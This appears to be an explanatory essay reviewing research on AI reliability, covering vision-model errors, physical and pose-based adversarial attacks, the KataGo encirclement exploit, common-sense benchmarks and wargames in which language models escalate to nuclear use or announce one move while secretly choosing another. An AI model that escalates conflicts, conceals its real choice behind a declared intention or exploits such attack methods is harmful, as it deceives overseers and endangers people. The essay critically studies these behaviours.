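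A system that makes humanlike errors in light haze might make much stranger ones in thick fog, although Xu and colleagues tested artificial distortions, not real fog. Their vision-language models were also versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much older than current chat models. The researchers also found that when a person and a model both got a moderately hard picture wrong, some models chose the same wrong label nearly as often as another person would, so some pictures apparently mislead people and machines in the same way.

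### Describing whole scenes

Describing a picture tests more of vision than choosing one of 16 labels does. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared human descriptions of 200 pictures with those of nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Half the pictures were ordinary photographs, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. The researchers collected 20 human descriptions of each picture and had 50 other people vote for the best one. They then scored the models' descriptions and the remaining human ones by how close they were in meaning to the winner.

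In one film frame, a boy laughs and yelps as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 model described this as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". A 2024 model described a medical professional giving a young patient an injection. On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked. The newer models did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so they probably had not just memorised the films.

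The newer models rarely overlooked, misidentified or invented an important object, but a single such error could be serious. In one of the few examples, a Gemini model mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun. A description with that mistake could still be accurate about nearly everything else in the picture.

The newer models also sometimes relied on different parts of a picture than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this by covering about a third of each picture at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. The evidence for any single picture is fairly weak because it is a correlation across only three covered versions. If the effect is real, a person and a model could describe a street the same way but differ once a parked van hides part of it.

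Other tasks still produce large gaps. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into an overall image. On one set of 60 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 18% and two people averaged 67%. The gap varied widely between types of task. The best model beat the human average 88% to 71% on one type, while people won 89% to 18% on another. Only seven people took part, and more capable models have come out since, so the exact figures aren't very informative. But anyone who had only seen a model do the first type of task would have badly overestimated how well it would do on the second.

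Asking a model the same question again does not reliably catch its errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examined models that list and locate the objects in a picture, and found that they tended to repeat their mistakes. The correlation between repeated runs was 0.60 to 0.98 for whether a model reported a given real object, and 0.23 to 0.93 for false reports. A second model shared only some of these errors, so it was better at revealing them than a second run of the first model. These results are more encouraging for the use of different models than those from 2020. Extra reasoning did not always help. On 20 pictures of computer screens, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 16 false items per screen without reducing the number of real items missed.

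### Training models on human judgements

If machines make strange errors because they group things differently from people, training them on human judgements of similarity may help. Psychologists collect these judgements by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives some examples. Shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

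*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) introduces a way to retrain models on human judgements about images. The existing dataset of these judgements covers only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model directly. The researchers therefore used it to adjust one model slightly, had that model produce millions of human-like judgements about other images, and trained further models on these.

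Retraining made the models much more human-like on the odd-one-out task. Before retraining, they agreed with the majority human answer 36% to 57% of the time on pictures from broadly different categories, compared with 33% for guessing. After retraining, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more than people agreed with each other (62%).

Robustness improved less. The researchers tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify but people find easier. Accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. If the model that gained the most is also the one the paper says improved 1.6-fold, its accuracy rose from about 16% to 25%, and it still misclassified three photographs in four. The gains were comparable to those of methods designed to improve robustness, though Muttenthaler and colleagues had not set out to do so. But a model that agrees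 with people about which picture is the odd one out may still fail on different pictures than they do, and its errors would be easier to foresee if it failed on the same ones.

### Objects in unusual poses

People usually still recognise an object when it is turned, even though turning changes its outline far more than blur or noise does. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer graphics to search for poses that would fool Inception-v3, a standard image classifier at the time. The search used 30 detailed 3D models of things found in traffic, such as school buses, taxis and traffic lights.

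The classifier recognised 83% of the pictures when the objects were in ordinary poses. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, it recognised the typical object only about 3% of the time. Turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right could cause an error. Across all the random poses, the classifier gave the 30 objects 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

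The 3% figure probably exaggerates the gap between machines and people, because many random poses put the object far from the camera and the researchers didn't test people on the same set. They also report that 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 as well. If ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of random poses, an overlap of about 97% would be expected even if the two networks' errors were unrelated, so the 99.4% would be only weak evidence of error consistency. The figure for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of images, is 75.5%.

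Adding bad poses to the training data did not solve the problem. The retrained classifier still did poorly on other objects of the same kinds, such as a different model of bus.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing human comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects against a plain background, upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit.

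| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat biased against the machines, because the researchers had selected nearly half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network. On the other rotated pictures, people were still almost perfect, while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%.

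With only 40 milliseconds to look, people did about as badly as the networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than with people's. All five networks labelled one rotated stretcher a matchstick, but most people identified it correctly even at 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks chose that label because the stretcher's legs look like matchsticks, while people relied on the structure of the whole object.

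Gemini's score shows that learned systems can handle unusual poses. The researchers couldn't tell whether it did so by comparing the two labels with the picture, as people might, or because it had trained on more pictures of this kind. All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better on the same test.

More recent results suggest viewpoint is still a problem in harder tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could judge how far a task had progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did much worse when the two showed the task from different angles. Prompting strong models such as GPT-5 to reason step by step helped only a little, and often made them worse when the angle was the same. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of robot-control models fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera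 viewpoint changed.

*PoseBench* (2026) suggests this is because almost none of the usual ways of training general vision models explicitly teach an object's pose, and many reward models for ignoring it. Ignoring pose helps a model recognise a bus from any side, but a self-driving car approaching the bus also needs to detect which way the bus is facing.

### Objects made to mislead

The tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers require exact control of the picture, which an enemy facing a camera doesn't have. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attacker in the physical world can act only on the object itself, even if they know exactly how the model works. The alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so it usually has to be larger, like the tape on the speed limit sign.

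The textbook treats poses as another means of attack. An attacker who knows which angles a model handles badly could place an unaltered object at one of them. Such an attack is hard to tell from an accident, since a lorry on its side after a crash may be in an equally unfamiliar pose.

When researchers make one classifier misidentify one altered object, they show that the attack is possible. To estimate the risk in use, they would have to repeat the test with many distances, lighting conditions and models, and find out how many people misidentify the object.

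### The Air Force target recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a military case of the same problem, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had performed well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

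Writers often blame this failure on the change of viewpoint, which is a plausible cause. Ollikka and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose, and a view from overhead is close to 90 degrees from a view from the side. But the sensor and the number of missiles changed as well, so we can't tell from the test how much of the drop was due to the angle. The figures are also one general's spoken estimate, and Defense One gives neither the number of images nor a definition of accuracy. An accuracy of 25% could mean that the program missed most of the missiles, or that it mostly reported missiles where there were none, which would be much worse for civilians near a target.

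Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A military might let a program act alone when its confidence is above 80% and send all other cases to an analyst. If the program is well calibrated, it will be right in at least 80% of the cases it handles alone. A program that is typically 90% confident but right only a quarter of the time would send few cases to the analyst and get most of the cases it handled alone wrong.

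Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. More varied data would probably help, but as Defense One points out, pedestrians are much easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly use artificial images to make up for missing photographs. Whether these work depends on how closely they match what the real sensor will record, which is difficult to check for an enemy weapon that nobody has photographed from above.

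### Thermal images

Drones and night-driving systems often use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light. Most vision-language models are trained mainly on ordinary colour pictures. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 of them on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. The models consistently failed at questions that required reasoning about temperature. They also did worse when the researchers displayed the same temperatures in different colours. They often defaulted to fixed answers or to answers that the question's wording made likely. Better prompts and further training produced only marginal gains.

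Correct answers can also be misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) asked models to explain their answers about infrared images and found that many correct answers were not based on heat. In some cases the model justified its answer by an object's shape or the reflection of headlights. When the researchers replaced the infrared image with a version translated into visible light, accuracy hardly changed, but the explanations mentioned heat less often. This effect was strongest in the more capable models.

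A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so these explanations are indirect evidence of a shortcut. If the models do rely on shape, they would be more likely to fail on a person under a blanket, or on a burnt-out vehicle that still looks like a working one.

### Moving scenes and several sensors

Nearly all of these experiments use single still pictures, while a car or drone captures many frames of the same object. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in five consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. If the detector always misses the same people, that chance is still 1 in 10. A test on unrelated pictures can't distinguish these possibilities.

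*From Seeing to Reporting* found that models tend to repeat their errors on the same picture, but Alcorn and colleagues found that a small rotation can change a model's answer. As a car approaches a pedestrian, its new views might therefore correct an error or introduce a new one. A system whose labels keep changing may also have trouble predicting where the object will go.

The human results have similar limits. Ollikka and colleagues' participants took about two seconds per picture when they had no time limit, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. A driver who gets only a glimpse may do no better than the participants who had 150 milliseconds. But a driver also sees how an object moves and what surrounds it, whereas the experiment used pictures with plain backgrounds. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate people's advantage on the road.

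Most recognition tests also include an object to recognise in every image. Participants choose between two labels, or sixteen, and one is always correct. A targeting system has to search large areas that usually contain no target, and an experiment without empty scenes cannot measure how often the system would report a target that isn't there.

A thermal camera can detect a person whom an ordinary camera misses in the dark, but to benefit from having both images, a model has to combine them correctly. *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports the accuracy of four existing vision-language models with colour images, thermal images and both. Molmo scored 88.7% with colour, 81.2% with thermal and 75.8% with both. Qwen2.5-VL also did worst with both, while the other two models' scores with both fell between their scores with colour and thermal alone. The questions may not have been equally hard in the three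 conditions, so these results don't prove that adding a second image lowered accuracy. A model that the researchers had trained specifically to combine the images scored 89.0% with both and 88.7% with colour alone.

Real vehicles and weapons may also combine cameras with radar or laser scanners, which measure different things at different moments. If the radar detects an object and the camera does not, the software needs a rule for which sensor to use. Its designers may set that rule by hand, and even a complete record of the camera's errors would not be enough to tell whether the rule is good.

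## Experiments on common sense and reasoning

A machine can recognise every object in a scene and still misjudge what they are for. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that adults apply without being told to. Researchers usually test it in language models by asking questions that look trivial and have one right answer.

### The car wash question

In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI later tested 53 models on this kind of question, and most also recommended walking.

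A likely reason is that the question resembles a much more common one, whether a short trip is worth driving. For 50 metres, "walk" is nearly always good advice. The question states the distance but doesn't mention that the car must go too, so a model can answer from the distance alone. The language model that gave the standard answer to an altered riddle about a surgeon made a similar mistake.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for instructions that would correct the error in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo changed the distance to the car wash to 100 metres and asked the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. One set told the model to work through four headings (situation, task, action and result) before answering. Another gave facts about the user, including that she was at home and her Honda was in the driveway.

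| Instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with the four headings | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with headings and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 of 20 |

The headings helped much more than the facts did. Each piece of a language model's answer depends on the text before it, and under "task" the model had to write down the purpose of the trip. In all 17 correct runs it wrote about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it wrote about the person. About 70% of the wrong answers across the study were based only on the distance. About 10% stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

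After each wrong answer, Jo also asked the model how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without the headings, the model then corrected itself in nearly every case. This suggests that it already had the necessary knowledge, although the follow-up question nearly reveals the answer.

### The same instructions in a longer prompt

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the four headings in a prompt of about ten lines, the model recommended driving in all 20 runs, and in all of another 100. Jo also put the headings in the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, which has more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be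 there.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to answer before reasoning. In one trial, the model first recommended walking, and a user who acted on that line would have left without the car. After going through the headings, the model concluded that the car had to be at the car wash and recommended driving.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test the long prompt with only those instructions removed. The prompt also included instructions to speak as a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. The follow-up did not include a test of Sonnet 4.6 without the headings, so the newer model may not have needed them.

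Whatever the cause, the short test predicted the finished product's performance very poorly. A developer who saw 120 correct answers in 120 runs would have expected nearly perfect results from InterviewMate, but it was wrong at least 70% of the time. The test measured the model with one particular prompt. Since the prompt is part of the input, adding 50 lines to it is a distribution shift that affects every question. Even the user's work history seems to have affected the answers, although it has no obvious relevance to a trip to the car wash.

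Developers change prompts all the time. Jo began the first study because InterviewMate had once answered "drive", but Jo could not reproduce that answer after many reasonable additions to the prompt. Wallach's warning that each feature added to a weapon can change its behaviour elsewhere also applies to prompts, even when the model stays the same.

### SaliTrap

Jo's studies used a single question and two models that newer ones have since replaced. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a much larger test with 1,145 questions. Each question asks for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible, and includes an average of six irrelevant numbers. The impossible steps include carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling an electric car with petrol, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes.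 To pass, a model must point out the problem and decline to produce the plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The overall ranking did not hold for every type of trap. When a tool lacked a property it needed, as the slotted spoon did, GPT-5.5 avoided the trap in 52.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 30.3%.

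Wu and colleagues designed the test to expose weaknesses and kept a question only if a model failed it, so low scores were partly built in. Four strong models took turns answering the candidate questions. When one spotted a trap in a naturally worded question, a language model rewrote the question to make the trap less obvious. All four were also among the 12 models in the final comparison. These figures therefore don't estimate how often models make such errors in everyday use.

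The scoring was also strict. GLM-5.1 passed only 27.1% of the questions, but in another 44.0% it recognised the problem and then did what the user asked anyway. A person might notice the warning in such an answer, but a program that extracted only the final number would miss it.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the relevant knowledge but that the misleading framing kept them from using it. They took the cases in which four models had recognised the trap but complied, and asked again in three ways: with a hint to check whether the plan was feasible, with an explicit statement of the problem, or with a plain question about the underlying fact. When asked the plain question, every model passed more than 90% of the cases it had failed. A tester who asked only whether a slotted spoon can hold water would therefore learn little about whether a model would plan a trip that depends on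 carrying water in one.

This experiment covered only answers in which the model had already shown that it recognised the problem, so it can't establish whether the models also had the knowledge when they never mentioned it. Wu and colleagues got better evidence on those cases when they tested two models on all the questions and told them in advance to check that the task was physically possible. Both did substantially better. An open-ended instruction like this worked better than requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility, perhaps because the models sometimes wrote the verdict and then ignored it.

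All 12 models failed the same 207 questions. Given their individual scores, they would all have failed only about 16 of the same questions if their failures had been unrelated. Asking a second model to check the first would therefore often not help with this kind of error. But Wu and colleagues collected no human answers, so some of the 207 questions may be unclear, or people may also get them wrong.

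### BrainBench

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, is smaller, with 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether someone whose boat needs repair should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Another asks whether to search online for help or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions that depend on an unstated physical requirement, like the one about the boat, were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%.

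Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, raised the overall scores of two models by about 3 percentage points but lowered their scores in some categories. GPT-5.4's score on simple physics fell by 26.7 points, though this could easily be chance because each category had only five questions.

Tang also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in every run. The best model did so on 74.0% of questions, about six points below its accuracy, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the gap was 16.3 points. It is unclear how many runs there were. Tang reports ten per question but a total of 300 answers per model, which would mean three runs, and the published percentages fit three. Three runs would be a less demanding test than ten, because a model that answered correctly each time could still fail on a later run.

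Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang wrote the questions to be trivially easy for people, but has no formal human baseline to confirm this.

### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording, according to the page of the same name by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. Humans average 83.7%.

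Models have improved quickly on this test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the table in November 2025 with 76.4%. In June 2026 Doroshenko, who lists benchmark records in a newsletter, recorded a new best of 81.9% for Claude Fable. On 16 November 2026, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still listed this as the top score and stated that people outperformed every tested model. By 21 November the SimpleBench team had struck out that claim.

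The correction fits figures in *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the web browser company Tabbit. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on the leaderboard of 8 September. Tabbit could not recheck these scores against the original, but the best models probably now exceed the human average.

That average comes from nine people who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if every answer were independent, random error would put the true average anywhere from about 79% to 89%, and differences between the nine people widen that range. The models' three-point lead is therefore too small to show that they are better than people at these questions, but the large lead people had in 2024 has clearly gone.

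The average also doesn't reveal whether a model would answer a slightly different version of the same question correctly.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 easy questions they had written, some with pictures, and three close variants of each. The variants changed details such as names or layout but required the same reasoning. They ran every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row.

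GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts and 92.4% by the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on single attempts and 63.0% by the stricter measure. All 18 models could answer at least one version of nearly every question, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly repeatable. If they had been random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the model gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and half from questions it missed only sometimes. Testers can reveal the occasional failures by repeating a question, but they have to find the right question to reveal the consistent ones.

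The version that a model fails is hard to find, because failing one version of a question only weakly predicts failing the others. Among the 12 best models, most question sets that caused any failure did so on just one of their four versions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The other three versions together accounted for only 11 of the 89 wrong answers, so testing only those three would have given little reason to worry about the fourth.

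Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so their error rates, like SaliTrap's, don't apply to ordinary use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished the questions, so the failures are not just peculiarities of the models used to select the questions.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, is a clearer case of high average skill with a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program only to beat it. Their program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

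The most effective attack lets KataGo surround a group of stones, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that a human player would easily have noticed the danger.

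The attacks on KataGo consist of ordinary legal moves that anyone can see, unlike the tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers. KataGo had not learned to defend against them in millions of practice games, presumably because it trained by playing against itself and the strategy came up too rarely.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, another trained over repeated rounds against new attackers, and a third program built with a different type of network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three programs. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

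Such a weakness should be relatively easy to fix in Go, since the rules never change and a program can play as many practice games as its owner can pay for. However, the attackers could play against their target as often as they liked, which an enemy could do with a weapon only after capturing or copying its software. The results show that such a weakness can exist in a very strong system and survive attempts to remove it, but not that an ordinary opponent would find it by chance.

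### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Critics of such tests reply that the wording is unfair to machines and that people do worse than researchers assume. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (*Open Mind*, 2026) makes this argument about an earlier study, whose researchers had concluded that language models lag behind people in understanding short, supposedly simple statements. The reanalysis found that they had overestimated people and underestimated the models.

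Both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that suggested a reasonable inference beyond the literal text. Some answers that looked like failures to understand may have come from reading the question as a person would. The scoring method also affected the results. Llama-2-70B's accuracy was close to perfect when the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each answer instead of relying on what it wrote. This is a strong result for a 2023 model, but chatbot users see only the written answer.

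The reanalysis concerns one earlier study of language comprehension, so it doesn't explain the failures on car wash questions or in Go. It does weaken untested claims that people would find a question easy, such as those in SaliTrap and BrainBench.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions before choosing the final set. People could use pen and paper but not a calculator or the internet. The researchers had already judged all the questions to be easy, yet people got only 80.3% right. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the people rather than to faulty questions. Three of the four people asked about an event that had never happened answered with the name of a real treaty, the kind of error people often call typical of language models.

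Kelly and colleagues then removed the questions that fewer than three people had answered correctly, along with others that were ambiguous or faulty. People scored 90.8% on the rest, partly because of this selection. If their errors were random, they would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶), a lower rate than 17 of the 18 models achieved. A person who understands a question will probably keep getting it right, so their true rate may be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

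People and models tended to fail on different kinds of question, but on these results it is wrong to say that people are reliable and machines are not. Across 19 categories of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The human and model scores come from somewhat different sets of questions, but five earlier models tested on all 315 candidate questions had most trouble with the same broad types of question as the later models.

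Even with a lower human baseline, the models still failed on questions that people found easy. When Kelly and colleagues looked only at the 86 question sets whose original version all four people had answered correctly, the models were about as unreliable as before. At least one model answered incorrectly at least once on 60 of those 86 original questions.

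## Simulated military decisions by language models

Researchers use wargames to study how language models make military decisions, which often have no right answer. They write a scenario and a menu of actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the model chooses from the menu, sometimes over many turns. The researchers score each choice for aggression or expected harm, and repeat the game to see how much the choices vary.

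*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) introduced a design that later studies followed. As described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played all eight nations in each game for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. A program summarised the consequences of each day's actions and added the summary to the next day's prompt. Each action was scored for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack.

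All five models escalated, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. All five models are now obsolete. The simulations also had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better.

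### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the US president, whose priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

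In the first move, players recommend a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfires, causing Chinese casualties. In the second move, players plan what to do next. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. Each model played 80 games per configuration, writing out a discussion among six imaginary experts before choosing.

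GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences, so these counts may overstate the agreement. The experts and all three models responded to China's posture but not detectably to the weapon's accuracy. This is surprising for the experts, since they were deciding whether to rely on the weapon.

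The models were more cautious than the experts in some choices and more aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. In the second move, all three favoured increasing defence production. GPT-3.5 also leaned towards calling up reserves or a draft, GPT-4 towards domestic intelligence work and GPT-4o towards special operations. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that models "can be more aggressive". Later papers that cite the study as showing that models simply are more aggressive overstate its conclusion.

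The models' aggression depended on how the researchers prompted them. The models were less aggressive when they chose actions without writing a discussion first. Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression and took GPT-4o beyond it. They also made all three models choose more actions, which moved them further from the experts. The researchers saw these results before choosing a discussion length of about 1,050 words per move for the main comparison, so some of the agreement with the experts may be due to that choice.

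Instructions could also backfire. Adding the president's priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting service members. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they recommended holding fire less often.

The simulated discussions were poor imitations of real ones. The imaginary experts hardly ever disagreed, even when prompted to. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's actions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame about the Arctic, makes the related criticism that simulated states can be so rational that they underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. A planner who used such a model to predict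 a reckless opponent could be badly misled.

Expert teams that had been aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second 94% of the time, and even those that had tried to de-escalate became aggressive 65% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 86%. A model that escalates after the misfire is therefore within the range of informed human judgement, even if it escalates more often than people do.

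*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The first round included only 63 human decisions, about one for each role and type of action, so the study can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed.

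### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports 21 multi-turn games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one in which each model played a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

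In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely went beyond nuclear posturing. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the tactical nuclear level in every one. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained. Payne accepts that the deadlines came with different stories, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

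The rules strongly encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that played to win had little reason to concede anything. The prompts also described one leader as highly tolerant of risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again.

Payne also included random accidents, which could raise a nuclear-level action by up to three steps but never lower it. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, there were 46 such accidents in the 21 games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because of accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne says this plainly, but writes elsewhere that GPT-5.2 "proved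 willing" to go that far.

The 95% figure may also overstate how often models chose to use nuclear weapons, because it covers every action at or above the tactical level, including some higher steps on the ladder that are only threats.

### One decision, asked repeatedly

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis that might escalate. Eight models recommended an action for a named country, choosing from options such as threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

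Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from counting answers instead of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the models or the way each side reacted to the other.

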